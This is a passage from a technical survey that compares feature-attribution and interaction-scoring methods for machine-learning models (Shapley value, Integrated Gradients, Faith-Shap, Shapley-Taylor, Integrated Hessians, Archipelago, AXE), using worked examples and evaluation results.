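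Any such method therefore meets the second and third criteria for whole effects, and the argument needs no Taylor series. It applies to the Shapley value for any model. It also applies to Integrated Gradients in ReLU networks, except when the line from the baseline to the input runs along a bend. Expected Gradients averages Integrated Gradients over baselines, so it passes too. These two criteria therefore add little to the older requirements.

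### What passing leaves undecided

The criteria require only that the shares within a group add up to 1, so a share can be negative. For g, shares of 10 and −9 in the joint effect of 2 would give attributions of 23 and −18. These would pass, as would any other two numbers that add up to 5. For any model and input where the group of all features has a nonzero effect, any list of attributions with the right total can come from some set of allowed shares. The criteria can rule out a method only because a method has to apply one rule to all models and inputs.

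None of the six passing methods is as extreme as that, but they still disagree. Deng and colleagues give the example of the term x1²·x2·x3², which Integrated Gradients divides by degree into 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/3. The two DeepLIFT rules can also disagree when a unit has inputs of both signs.

### Equal shares or shares by degree

The case for equal shares is that removing any member of a group removes the whole effect, so every member is equally necessary. Equal shares also stay the same if someone records a feature in a different form, such as area instead of side length, while shares by degree can change.

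The case for shares by degree treats x1²·x2 as a product of three factors, two of which are the same feature. Suppose the data contained x1 in two identical columns and the model multiplied both columns and x2 together. Equal division would give the two columns 2/3 of the effect in total, but it gives x1 only 1/2 when there is a single column, so it is sensitive to a change in the data format that arguably shouldn't matter. Division by degree gives x1 2/3 either way.

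In their 2021 version, Deng and colleagues call both rules reasonable and say the choice should depend on the application. In their example, three partners invest x1 = 10, x2 = 2 and x3 = 1, and their joint profit is x1·x2² + x1³·x2 + x1²·x2·x3² = 2,240. The Shapley value gives the first two partners 1,086.7 each, while Integrated Gradients gives them 1,593.3 and 566.7. Deng and colleagues consider Integrated Gradients more suitable here because a partner who invests more deserves a higher return. For neighbouring pixels in an image, they prefer the Shapley value because a brighter pixel doesn't necessarily help more to identify the object.

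The investment example is less convincing than it looks because the degree rule divides profit according to the exponents, not the amounts invested. If the first two partners swap their investments, the profit is 320. The partner who now invests five times as much as the other gets 161.3, only 13% more than the other's 142.7. With a profit of x1·x2, the two would get equal shares however much each invested, so someone who wants returns in proportion to investment needs a different rule.

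The pixel example has a similar problem. In 2023, Deng and colleagues blamed Integrated Gradients' shares for a possible bias toward bright pixels, but in earlier versions of the paper they had blamed the black baseline. The earlier explanation seems better, because the shares depend on exponents, not brightness. However, that explanation applies equally to the Shapley value, so it is no reason to prefer equal shares.

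Equal shares seem the safer default for features that are either present or absent, such as words or objects, because exponents have no clear meaning there. For continuous measurements in natural units, the choice is much closer. In both cases, the analyst is adding a requirement that the three criteria don't help them choose.

### The objection from negative interactions

Some researchers reject complete allocation, although it looks like the least controversial criterion. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that it can give an important feature a low score when features are redundant or when the output saturates (is already close to its limit). The features then have negative interaction effects, which a method that allocates every effect in full has to subtract from at least one feature's score.

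Their argument starts from the origins of completeness in game theory. Splitting the whole payoff makes sense if the players have good reason to work together, as they do in a convex game, where a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one. Chang and colleagues prove that a game is convex exactly when no two players ever interact negatively, whichever others have already joined. Neural networks often break this condition, partly because of components such as max pooling, which passes on only the largest of several values.

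Their main example has eight features, each either on (1) or off (0):

f = max(x1, x2, x3, 4·x4) + max(6·x5, 6·x6, 6·x7, 7·x8).

With all features on, the output is 4 + 7 = 11. Feature 8 contributes the largest number in the formula, but its Shapley value is 2.5, lower than feature 4's 3.25. Features 5, 6 and 7 can nearly replace feature 8, so it adds little whenever one of them is already on.

Chang and colleagues also give an example of saturation, 10·σ(7·x1 + 6·x2) + 10·σ(2·x3 + 0.1·x4), where σ is the standard sigmoid. Either x1 or x2 alone can bring the first sigmoid close to its maximum, so x1 gets a Shapley value of only 2.51, while x3 gets 3.73 despite its smaller coefficient.

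### Counting only positive interactions

Their alternative rule, Aggregated Positive Interactions (API), uses the interaction between features i and j when the features in a set T are already on:

I_ij(T) = f(x_{T ∪ {i, j}}) − f(x_{T ∪ {i}}) − f(x_{T ∪ {j}}) + f(x_T).

This is the change in what feature i adds once j is also on. The attribution is

a_i = f(x_{{i}}) − f(x′) + Σ_{j ≠ i} Σ_T |T|! (n − 1 − |T|)! / n! · max(I_ij(T), 0),

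where T runs over all sets that contain neither i nor j. Without the max, this formula gives the Shapley value. With it, negative interactions count as zero. The two rules agree on g, where the only interaction is positive, and both give 4 and 1.

In the sigmoid example, API raises x1 to 4.99 and x3 to 3.81. The table compares it with other scores for the eight-feature model, treating the features as continuous for Integrated Gradients:

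| Feature | Output with only this feature on | Loss when removed | Shapley value | Integrated Gradients | API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 5, 6 and 7 (each) | 6 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 2.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 32 | 4 | 11 | 11 | 32 |

API ranks feature 8 first, as Chang and colleagues intended, but its scores add up to 32, while the model's output is 11. Every interaction in this model is negative or zero, so API returns each feature's single-feature effect.

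The rule can highlight features that the Shapley value misses. In a film review that a language model classified as negative, the highest Shapley values marked only the words "hardly be", while API marked the whole phrase "can hardly be taken seriously on any level". In an image test, Chang and colleagues added patches in order of their scores until the classifier's output almost matched its original output. On average, this took 203 of the 400 patches with API and 282 with sampled Shapley values. They estimated the interactions from gradients to save time, so these results are for an approximation of the rule.

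API violates linearity as well as completeness. The models x1·x2 and −x1·x2 add up to zero, so linearity requires each feature's attributions in the two models to add up to zero. But at (1, 1), API gives each feature 1/2 in the first model and 0 in the second.

Discarding negative interactions can also hide a feature that matters. Suppose a model outputs 1 for "good", 0 for "not" and 0 for "not good". API gives "good" a score of 1 and "not" a score of 0, although adding "not" to "good" lowers the output from 1 to 0. The Shapley values are 1/2 for "good" and −1/2 for "not". Chang and colleagues say that a zero score means only that a feature cannot raise the output. They advise care in regression, where a fall in the output can be as meaningful as a rise.

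### What a defender of completeness can reply

A defender can argue that feature 8's low score is not a mistake. Removing feature 8 lowers the output by 1, while removing feature 4 lowers it by 3. If importance depends partly on how hard a feature is to replace, feature 4 should score higher. The objection depends on defining importance as what a feature could contribute alone, which the single-feature effects already measure.

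The eight-feature example also doesn't show that completeness causes the low Shapley value. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness and still gives feature 8 the full 7, because feature 8 determines the second maximum all the way from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value is lower because it shares the overlap equally among the features. This argument is weaker for the sigmoid example, where Integrated Gradients gives 2.69 to x1 and 3.72 to x3. When either of two features is enough to produce nearly the same output, any complete method has to give at least one of them much less than it could produce alone.

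The analyst can also treat redundant features as one. If features 5 to 8 are merged, the merged feature has a Shapley value of 7, features 1 to 4 together have 4, and the total is still 11. This removes the undervaluation without discarding any effects, but the analyst has to know which features are redundant.

The game-theoretic argument is probably the weakest part of the objection. Players need a fair payoff because they can refuse to join a coalition that doesn't benefit them, a choice that pixels and words don't have. Completeness only requires a model's feature scores to add up to a set total, and whether an analyst needs that depends on how they will use the scores.

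## Scoring pairs and larger groups of features

If a method scores the interaction effect separately instead of dividing it among the features, the analyst doesn't have to choose between equal shares and shares by degree. For g, it can report 3 for the first feature, 0 for the second and 2 for the pair.

Pair scores also keep information that single-feature scores lose. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a network that outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is on and 0 otherwise. With both features on and a baseline of (0, 0), each feature has a single-feature effect of 1 and the pair has an interaction effect of −2. Integrated Gradients gives both features 0, the same scores as when both are off, but the interaction effect of −2 distinguishes the two inputs.

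Splitting a joint effect equally between two features loses information that can matter in practice. Belahcen and Mussard describe a loan applicant with no checking account and a poor credit history. Changing both would raise the applicant's score, partly because of a joint effect. An equal split credits each change with half of that effect, but an applicant who makes only one change gets none of it.

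The number of scores grows quickly with group size. For 20 features, a method produces 210 scores if it reports single features and pairs, 1,350 if it adds triples, and over a million if it reports every group. Most methods therefore set a largest group size, k, and need a rule for effects that involve more than k features.

For example, at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the function x1·x2·x3 has only one effect, a three-way interaction of size 1. If k is 2, a method scores only single features and pairs, so no group matches that effect. Scores of 0 for every single feature and pair would reproduce the output on seven of the eight masked inputs, all but the full input. But completeness requires the scores to add up to 1, so a complete method has to give nonzero scores to single features or pairs that have no effect of their own.

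### The Shapley interaction index

The oldest of these scores comes from game theory. It uses the interaction of a group S when the features in another set T are already on:

Δ_S(T) = Σ_{L ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · f(x_{T ∪ L}).

If T is empty, this is the Harsanyi dividend H(S). The Shapley interaction index averages it over all sets T that contain no member of S:

I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} |T|! (n − |T| − |S|)! / (n − |S| + 1)! · Δ_S(T).

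For a pair, the index measures how much one feature's Shapley value changes when the other goes from always absent to always present. For a single feature, it is the ordinary Shapley value.

In the three-way example, the interaction between features 1 and 2 is 0 when feature 3 is absent and 1 when it is present. The two cases have equal weight, so the pair scores 1/2, as do the other two pairs. Each single feature scores 1/3. The pair and single-feature scores add up to 3/2 + 1 = 5/2, although the output is 1.

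The excess grows with the size of the group. An effect of 1 among r features gives each pair 1/(r − 1), so the pairs add up to r/2, or 5 for ten features. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, object that the Shapley interaction index amplifies interactions and can give them seemingly wrong signs. It is still a reasonable measure of how one feature's presence changes another's Shapley value, but its scores don't divide up a prediction.

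### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed an index that satisfies completeness. For groups smaller than k, the score is just the dividend H(S). For groups of exactly k features, it is

I(S) = (k/n) · Σ_{T ⊆ N∖S} Δ_S(T) / C(n − 1, |T|).

The formula comes from adding the features in a random order. For each order, the method measures a group's interaction with only the features that come before all of its members turned on. An effect that involves more than k features goes to whichever k of them come last. Every set of k of these features is equally likely to come last, so each set gets an equal share of the effect. With k = 1, this is the Shapley value.

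In the three-way example, the sum for features 1 and 2 has a term of 0 for the empty set and a term of 1/C(2, 1) = 1/2 for feature 3. Multiplying the sum by 2/3 gives the pair a score of 1/3. The other two pairs also score 1/3 and each single feature scores 0, so the total is 1.

The single-feature scores are easy to interpret because they contain nothing from larger groups. The pair scores can combine a pair's own interaction with a share of interactions among larger groups, so a score of 1/3 could come from either, as Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge. A larger k reduces this mixing but makes the explanation longer.

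### Faith-Shap

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, treat the scores as a simplified model. To predict the output on a masked input, an analyst adds up the scores of all groups whose features are present. Faith-Shap chooses the scores E(T) that make these predictions as accurate as possible, by minimising

Σ_S μ(S) · [f(x_S) − Σ_{T ⊆ S, |T| ≤ k} E(T)]².

The weight μ(S) is proportional to (n − 1) / (C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)). The baseline and the full input have infinite weight, so the scores must reproduce the model's output on both exactly, which guarantees completeness.

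In the three-way example, every single feature has the same score a and every pair has the same score b, by symmetry. Completeness requires 3a + 3b = 1, so b = 1/3 − a. The prediction is a with one feature on and 2a + b = a + 1/3 with two on, while the correct output is 0 in both cases. All six of these masked inputs have equal weight, so Faith-Shap minimises a² + (a + 1/3)². The minimum is at a = −1/6, which gives b = 1/2.

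The general solution starts from the dividend and adds a correction for effects that are too large to report:

E(S) = H(S) + (−1)^(k − |S|) · |S|/(k + |S|) · C(k, |S|) · Σ_{T ⊃ S, |T| > k} C(|T| − 1, k) / C(|T| + k − 1, k + |S|) · H(T).

The negative scores of −1/6 offset the pair scores of 1/2, which would otherwise make the predicted output too high when two features are on. They don't mean that any feature in x1·x2·x3 lowers the output, because none does, either alone or with others.

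### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues use gradients instead. An Integrated Gradients attribution is itself a function of the input, so they apply Integrated Gradients to it a second time, to measure how much feature j contributes to the attribution of feature i. The score of a pair adds both directions:

I({i, j}) = 2 (x_i − x_i′)(x_j − x_j′) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ s·t · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (x′ + s·t·(x − x′)) ds dt.

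The score of a single feature is what feature i contributes to its own attribution:

I({i}) = (x_i − x_i′) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i ds dt + (x_i − x_i′)² ∫₀¹∫₀¹ s·t · ∂²f/∂x_i² ds dt,

with the derivatives taken at the same points. The name comes from the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives.

For x1·x2·x3, the second derivative for features 1 and 2 is x3, which equals s·t along the path. The integral of s²·t² is 1/9, so the pair scores 2/9. The first derivative for feature 1 is x2·x3 = s²·t², so feature 1 scores 1/9. The scores for the three pairs and three single features add up to 6/9 + 3/9 = 1.

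When the baseline is zero and a Taylor term of total degree K contains each feature i to the power κ_i, each single feature i receives (κ_i/K)² of the term's value and each pair of features i and j receives 2·κ_i·κ_j/K². These fractions add up to 1 because they are the expansion of (κ1/K + ... + κn/K)², and the sum in parentheses equals 1.

In ReLU networks, second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace the ReLUs with softplus units, without retraining, and the resulting scores apply to the smoothed network.

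### What separates the methods

The table compares the scores for g and for the three-way effect, with groups of at most two features.

| Method | g: first feature, second feature, pair | x1·x2·x3: each feature, each pair | Total for x1·x2·x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 4, 1, 2 | 1/3, 1/2 | 5/2 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 3, 0, 2 | 0, 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 3, 0, 2 | −1/6, 1/2 | 1 |
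| Integrated Hessians | 3.89, 0.22, 0.89 | 1/9, 2/9 | 1 |

Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap agree on g because both return the dividends when no effect involves more than k features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn make this property a requirement by extending the baseline test for interactions, one of their axioms for a full split, to methods that score groups of at most k features. If a function is a pure interaction of at most k features, the method must not give any score to a smaller group of those features. Integrated Hessians and the Shapley interaction index fail this test.

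The interaction distribution axiom, from Dhamdhere and colleagues, requires a method to assign any effect that involves more than k features only to groups of exactly k. Shapley-Taylor is the only method that satisfies this axiom together with completeness, linearity, symmetry and a rule for features without interactions. Faith-Shap violates the interaction distribution axiom by giving −1/6 to single features.

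Tsai and colleagues instead require the scores to fit the outputs on all masked inputs as closely as possible. In the three-way example, the squared errors add up to 1/6 for Faith-Shap, 1/3 for Shapley-Taylor and 0.63 for Integrated Hessians. But the best fit depends on how the masked inputs are weighted. With equal weights for all of them, including the baseline and the full input, the best scores are −1/4 for each feature, 1/2 for each pair and 1/8 for the empty group. These scores don't add up to the output. Tsai and colleagues choose their weights because no others give scores that also satisfy completeness, linearity, symmetry and the zero rule for features that have no effect.

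The main example against interaction distribution in "Faith-Shap" is a task for 11 people. One person alone produces nothing, and a larger team of m people produces m − p·m(m − 1)/2, where p measures how badly pairs of people cooperate. If p = 0.2, five or six people produce 3, but all 11 produce 0. Shapley-Taylor gives every person and every pair a score of 0, as if nobody had any effect. Each pair has a dividend of 1.8, but its shares of larger groups' dividends cancel this exactly. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.191, which fits people who are useful but get in each other's way.

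This is a serious problem for Shapley-Taylor, but Faith-Shap also errs here, predicting 0.95 for one person alone, who actually produces 0. Its prediction for a team of five is 2.84, close to the true 3. Shapley-Taylor is the better choice for learning what a feature does by itself, while Faith-Shap gives a better short summary of how the model behaves across many masked inputs.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also define Sum of Powers, a version of Shapley-Taylor that uses gradients. Both methods divide an effect involving more than k features among groups of exactly k, but Sum of Powers does so in proportion to the total degree of each group's features. For x1²·x2·x3 with k = 2, it gives 3/8 to each pair that contains x1 and 1/4 to the other pair, while Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3. For effects involving more than k features, the user therefore again has to choose between equal shares and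 shares by degree. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists and recommend choosing according to the application.

### Leakage into single-feature scores

Integrated Hessians assigns part of an interaction to single features, even for a function as simple as x1·x2. At (1, 1), the pair scores 1/2 and each single feature scores 1/4, so single features get half of the interaction although neither has any effect alone. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) call this leakage in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. They found it in a small transformer that adds integers, where Integrated Hessians gave a minus sign its own score even though a minus sign has no effect on a sum until a number follows it.

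The correction by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn is simple. They compute the dividends of single features and pairs, report them directly, and apply Integrated Hessians only to the rest of the model:

I*(T) = H(T) + I(T) computed on f − Σ_{|S| ≤ 2} H(S),

where each H(S) varies with the input, as a synergy function. For x1·x2, the pair now gets the full 1, and for g, the scores become 3, 0 and 2. The scores for x1·x2·x3 stay at 1/9 and 2/9, because all of that effect is in the remainder. The correction therefore stops leakage from pairs but not from larger groups.

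Unlike the corrected scores, the original scores give the exact Integrated Gradients attribution if an analyst adds half of each pair's score to each of its members. For g, the first feature gets 3.89 + 0.44 = 4.33 and the second gets 0.22 + 0.44 = 0.67. The corrected scores give 4 and 1, which are the Shapley values. The original version of Integrated Hessians can therefore break down an existing Integrated Gradients explanation by partner, as Janizek and colleagues intended.

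The 1/4 that each feature gets in x1·x2 also has a meaning under this interpretation. Integrated Gradients gives feature 1 an attribution of x1·x2/2, which depends equally on both features, so half of it is due to x1's own value. Reading this 1/4 as the effect of x1 alone is a mistake. Janizek and colleagues encourage that mistake by calling the score a "main effect", the usual statistical name for a variable's effect by itself.

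The original also takes less compute because it needs no masked inputs. The correction needs the dividends of all pairs, which for 500 features means about 125,000 model outputs.

Baniecki and colleagues propose meta-attributions, which break down an attribution without leakage. They take any single-feature method that can run on masked inputs and keep feature i unmasked. The method's score for i when every other feature is masked counts as i's individual effect. They then unmask the other features and use the Shapley value to divide the resulting change in i's score among them. Feature j's share is the meta-attribution from j to i.

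For g, Integrated Gradients gives the first feature a score of 3 when it is alone and 4.33 when the second is also on, so the meta-attribution from the second feature to the first is 1.33. The meta-attribution from the first to the second is 0.67, because the second feature's score rises from 0 to 0.67 when the first is on. The individual effects are 3 and 0, so they include none of the interaction, and the scores add up to the original attributions.

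Baniecki and colleagues prove that adding the two directions for each pair gives Sum of Powers if the original method is Integrated Gradients, and Shapley-Taylor with k = 2 if it is the Shapley value.

They present the directions as additional information about how features influence each other. In g, the 1.33 and 0.67 are just the two features' shares of the interaction effect under division by degree. With the Shapley value, both directions are 1. The asymmetry comes from the choice of attribution method and isn't independent evidence that one feature influences the other more.

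Meta-attributions also keep any faults of the original method. For g, Gradient×Input gives scores of 7 and 2, which its meta-attributions split into 3 + 4 and 0 + 2. This removes the leakage, but the scores still add up to 9 when the output is 5.

### Archipelago and the score of a whole group

Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does This Interaction Affect Me?*, argue that methods such as Shapley-Taylor and Integrated Hessians confuse an interaction's importance with its attribution. Importance is how far a group's effect departs from the sum of its members' effects, while attribution should be what the group contributes to the prediction. In their example, a language model classifies "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie" as negative, yet both methods give positive scores to word pairs such as "bad, awful", which looks absurd in a negative review.

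The positive sign comes from redundancy. Suppose "bad" alone lowers the score by 1, "awful" alone lowers it by 1, and both together lower it by 1.2. The interaction effect is −1.2 + 1 + 1 = 0.8. It is positive because the second word lowers the score by only 0.2 more once the first is present, not because the pair makes the review sound better.

Their framework, Archipelago, uses separate formulas for finding groups and for scoring them. To find groups, it computes a strength for every pair:

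strength(i, j) = ½ · [Δ_{ij}(all other features)² + Δ_{ij}(no other features)²].

(The original also divides by the distances between the input and baseline values, which Tsang and colleagues set to 1 for text and images.) It then merges overlapping pairs, so that strong interactions between features 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3 produce one group of three. The attribution of a group is

A(S) = f(x_S) − f(x′).

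Archipelago's score for a group is the sum of all dividends inside it, including those of single features. For "bad, awful" the score is −1.2, as a reader would expect. For x1·x2·x3, every pair has a strength of 1/2, so Archipelago merges all three features and gives the group a score of 1. Archipelago sets no limit on group size, so it doesn't need a rule for effects that involve more features than a limit would allow.

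Tsang and colleagues support the formula with an axiom called Set Attribution. If a model is a sum of functions of separate groups of features, each equal to zero at the baseline, then each group should get the value of its own function. In x1·x2 + x3, for example, the first two features should get x1·x2 and the third should get x3. Since g can't be written as a function of x1 plus a function of x2, its pair should get all 5, whereas Shapley-Taylor gives it 2.

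Tsang and colleagues also give a counterexample for the other methods, the function ReLU(x1 + x3 + 1) + ReLU(x2) + 1. They say Integrated Hessians gives feature 2 a score of zero because it relies on second derivatives, but they overlook the first-order term in its single-feature formula. Janizek and colleagues prove that a feature without interactions gets its full Integrated Gradients attribution. For feature 2, that attribution is not zero when x2 is positive and its baseline value is zero.

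The distinction between importance and attribution is right, but it doesn't show that the other methods are mistaken. Shapley-Taylor scores a pair separately from its members, so a reader has to add the words' own scores of −1 and −1 to the pair's score of 0.8 to get its total contribution of −1.2. Archipelago gives the −1.2 directly, but two words that each contribute −0.6 and don't interact would get the same score, so a reader can't tell from the score alone whether there is an interaction.

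Archipelago's completeness is also easily lost, because the proof assumes that no interactions remain between different groups. In a network where most features interact at least slightly, merging every overlapping pair would produce one group with the whole prediction as its score, which is complete but uninformative. Tsang and colleagues therefore use a cutoff to merge only the strongest pairs in their visualisations. *H-Sets* (2026), a method for finding interacting groups in image classifiers, limits Archipelago to five groups when comparing the two. Any interaction that a cutoff leaves out is missing from the total. If the pair in g fell below the cutoff, the scores would be 3 and 0, which sum to 3 when the output is 5.

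### Redundant features and switched-off features

A pair score can also leave out how the features interact. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares two models, each with two on-off inputs. The first outputs 1 if at least one feature is on, and the second outputs 1 only if both are. If absent features are equally likely to be on or off, the first model at (1, 1) has a pair score of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25, and the second model at (1, 0) has a pair score of 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25. The scores are equal, even though the second feature makes the first redundant in the first model and prevents it from having any effect in the second.

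Oh separates these cases by running the model in four states: the full input, the input without feature i, feature i alone, and neither. Background data fills in whatever is absent. The comparison gives three numbers:

- the standalone effect, which is what feature i changes by itself;
- the in-context effect, which is what it changes when all the other features are present;
- the effect of the other features without it.

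The interaction effect is the in-context effect minus the standalone effect. In both models, the first feature has a standalone effect of 0.25 and an in-context effect of 0, but the other feature's effect is +0.25 in the first model and −0.25 in the second. This is why Oh labels the first feature "redundant" in one model and "gated" in the other. The remaining labels are "inactive", "standalone", "amplified" and "reversed".

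On eight real datasets, 45% to 57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values had different labels. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large standalone effect, and its interaction effect changed sign at a body mass index of 30. A single score for smoking would not show that change.

The labels don't require a new way to measure interactions, since Oh found that they worked about as well when calculated from Shapley interaction values and the attributions of the other features. In the two small models, the pair scores are identical, but the second feature's own score is positive in one and negative in the other. Readers therefore need the single-feature scores to interpret the pair scores.

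Oh's interaction effect, though, includes every joint effect of feature i in full, as Occlusion-1 does, so it is not a share of the prediction. For x1·x2·x3, each feature has an interaction effect of 1, and the three add up to 3.

### The cost of exact group scores

Exact Faith-Shap scores require the model's output on all 2ⁿ masked inputs. Tsai and colleagues usually estimate the scores by fitting the regression to a sample of those inputs. For 15-word film reviews and k = 2, they needed about 890 model outputs to reach a given accuracy, compared with about 2,800 for Shapley-Taylor and 4,000 for the Shapley interaction index. Needing fewer outputs makes Faith-Shap attractive even to analysts with no strong view on the axioms.

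*TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) speeds up the exact calculation. The correction in the Faith-Shap formula depends only on the sizes of the groups S and T, not on which features they contain, so the algorithm can go through the features one at a time while keeping track of two counts. Existing software builds a table with 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns, or about a trillion entries for 20 features. The new algorithm avoids this table and computes the scores for 20 features in under 10 seconds. On six datasets, it was up to 280 times faster than a baseline implementation and used up to 290 times less memory.

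But the algorithm starts from a complete list of model outputs, so for 20 features an analyst still has to run the model about a million times. For a large language model, that step would take far longer than the 10 seconds.

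## Tests on model outputs and on models with planted interactions

Besides checking a method's formula against the criteria and axioms, an analyst can test its scores against the model's behaviour. For example, the analyst can remove features and check whether the scores predict the change in output. Such a test requires access to the model but no true attribution.

### Predicting the effect of removals

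Infidelity, a measure that Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2019, is the average squared error of these predictions:

infidelity = average over p of [p1·a1 + ... + pn·an − (f(x) − f(x − p))]².

Here p lists how much the test lowers each feature, and a smaller result is better. The formula treats each score as a rate per unit of change. For the model g(x1, x2) = 3·x1 + 2·x1²·x2, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), removing a feature lowers it by 1, so its rate and its contribution are the same number.

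Removing the first feature of g lowers the output by 5, removing the second lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 5. Only scores of 5 and 2 match the first two changes, but they predict a loss of 7 for the third, so no pair of scores fits all three. In any two-feature model, the separate losses add up to the joint loss plus the interaction effect. That effect is 2 here, and additive scores can fit all three changes only when it is zero.

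If the three removals are equally likely, the best possible scores for g are 4.33 and 1.33. Each prediction is then off by 0.67, and the infidelity is 0.44. For two features that each change by 1 and have an interaction effect of H, the minimum infidelity is H²/9. This error comes from the interaction in the model, and no method that reports one number per feature can remove it. Infidelity can therefore be used to compare methods on the same model, but a higher value on another model may only mean that its interactions are stronger.

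### A weak link to the three criteria

Deng and colleagues (2023) checked whether methods that meet more of their three criteria do better on older measures. They trained two small sigmoid networks on MNIST, one fully connected and one convolutional, and measured infidelity by removing squares of pixels. Methods that met all three criteria usually had lower infidelity, but some methods with low infidelity did not meet all three.

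The second measure was bounding-box accuracy, the fraction of the m highest-scoring pixels that lie inside a hand-drawn box around an object, where m is the number of pixels in the box. Deng and colleagues used two image classifiers, VGG-16 and VGG-19, on ImageNet photographs whose box covered less than a third of the picture. A random ranking would score below 33% on these. The methods that met all three criteria did only "a bit better on average".

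This only weakly supports the criteria. The number of criteria met is a coarse measure, since Occlusion-patch meets one and every other method meets two or three. A method also scores lower on bounding-box accuracy when it correctly shows that a network uses the background, as in the butterfly example.

Infidelity is more closely related to the criteria, but it does not consistently reward complete allocation. Suppose ten pixels have an interaction effect of 1 and no other effects. Removing a square that covers three of them lowers the output by 1. The Shapley value predicts a drop of 0.3 and Occlusion-1 predicts 3, so the Shapley value is closer. If the square covers only one of them, the output still falls by 1, which Occlusion-1 predicts exactly, while the Shapley value predicts 0.1. Which method does better depends on how the squares overlap with the interactions.

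### AXE and misleading explanations

A removed square can also leave a picture unlike anything in the training data. The AXE test by Rawal and colleagues avoids this problem by never running the model on altered inputs. They start from three principles:

- Local contextualization: the measure should not always prefer the same explanation for every data point.
- Model relativism: it should not always prefer the same explanation after the model changes.
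- On-manifold evaluation: the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs should not affect the result.

AXE measures how well the features that an explanation ranks highest predict the model's output. For each data point, it keeps only the n features with the largest absolute scores. It then finds the point's k nearest neighbours on those features and uses the model's outputs for the neighbours to predict its output for the point. The final score is the accuracy of these predictions over the dataset.

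Rawal and colleagues applied AXE to the diabetes patient whose four explanations disagreed. With n = 4 and k = 5 neighbours, SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and plain gradients 0.4. Each step of 0.2 corresponds to a single neighbour, so the scores are weak evidence for a ranking. They also don't show whether body mass index pushed the network toward the diagnosis or away from it, because AXE ignores the signs of attributions.

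The main experiment concerned fairwashing, in which someone uses an explanation to hide that a model relies on a protected feature such as race or sex. Rawal and colleagues rebuilt models from a 2019 attack by Slack and colleagues. These models' predictions depend only on the protected feature, but the models are built so that LIME or SHAP reports a harmless "foil" feature instead. The models used three datasets on credit and criminal justice, which gave ten cases. For each case, Rawal and colleagues wrote accurate explanations that ranked the protected feature first and false ones that ranked a foil first.

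AXE scored the honest explanations between 0.955 and 1.000 and the false ones between 0.680 and 0.765, so it ranked the honest ones higher in all ten cases. The comparison included two measures that perturb features. One records how much the output changes when the top-ranked features vary, and it failed in three cases. The other does the same for the lowest-ranked features and failed in seven.

This is good evidence that AXE can expose a hidden feature, but each model depended on only one feature, so the experiment contained no interactions.

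### An exclusive-or function

An exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two on-off features is on, illustrates how AXE treats an effect that comes entirely from an interaction. Suppose a third on-off feature has no effect and all eight combinations of the three features are equally common in the data.

With n = 1, AXE keeps one column. Whichever column it keeps, half of the neighbours have an output of 1 and half have 0, so every explanation scores about 0.5, even one that ranks the unused feature first. With n = 2, keeping the two real features gives a score of 1, because all neighbours with the same values have the same output. Keeping one real feature and the unused one still gives 0.5. AXE can therefore detect a purely joint effect, but only if n is at least as large as the group of interacting features. Rawal and colleagues also describe a version that combines the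 scores for all values of n, which would detect the effect too.

The result also depends on the reference. If absent features take values drawn from the data, neither of the two used features has a single-feature effect. The Shapley value gives each of them 0.25 or −0.25 and the unused feature 0, so the top two are correct for every input. With a baseline of zeros and both features on, the single-feature and interaction effects cancel, so all three features score 0 and the choice of the top two is arbitrary. AXE would give this explanation a lower score, which seems right, since the explanation doesn't show a reader which features matter.

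AXE doesn't test how a method divides the joint effect. For g, the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion-1 and Gradient×Input all rank x1 above x2, so they get the same score. Rawal and colleagues criticize older measures because very different explanations can get the same score if they rank the features in the same order, but this is also true of AXE.

### Reconstructing outputs from interactions

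A test for interaction scores can use them to predict the model's output on masked inputs. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, evaluate their search algorithm this way. They draw 10,000 random masks for each input, predict the output for each mask from the explanation, and compute

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average output).

A score of 1 means a perfect match, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and negative scores are worse than that.

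The tests used a sentiment classifier on film reviews and a small Llama model on two question-answering datasets. DROP requires counting and arithmetic over a paragraph, and HotpotQA requires combining several Wikipedia articles. The features were words, except in HotpotQA, where they were sentences. The table compares SPEX with the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's effect over all masked inputs with equal weight, and with Faith-Banzhaf and Faith-Shap, which score single features and pairs. Faith-Banzhaf gives all masked inputs equal weight in its fit, while Faith-Shap gives more weight to inputs with almost none or almost all of their features masked.

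| Inputs | SPEX | Faith-Banzhaf (pairs) | Faith-Shap (pairs) | Banzhaf value | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
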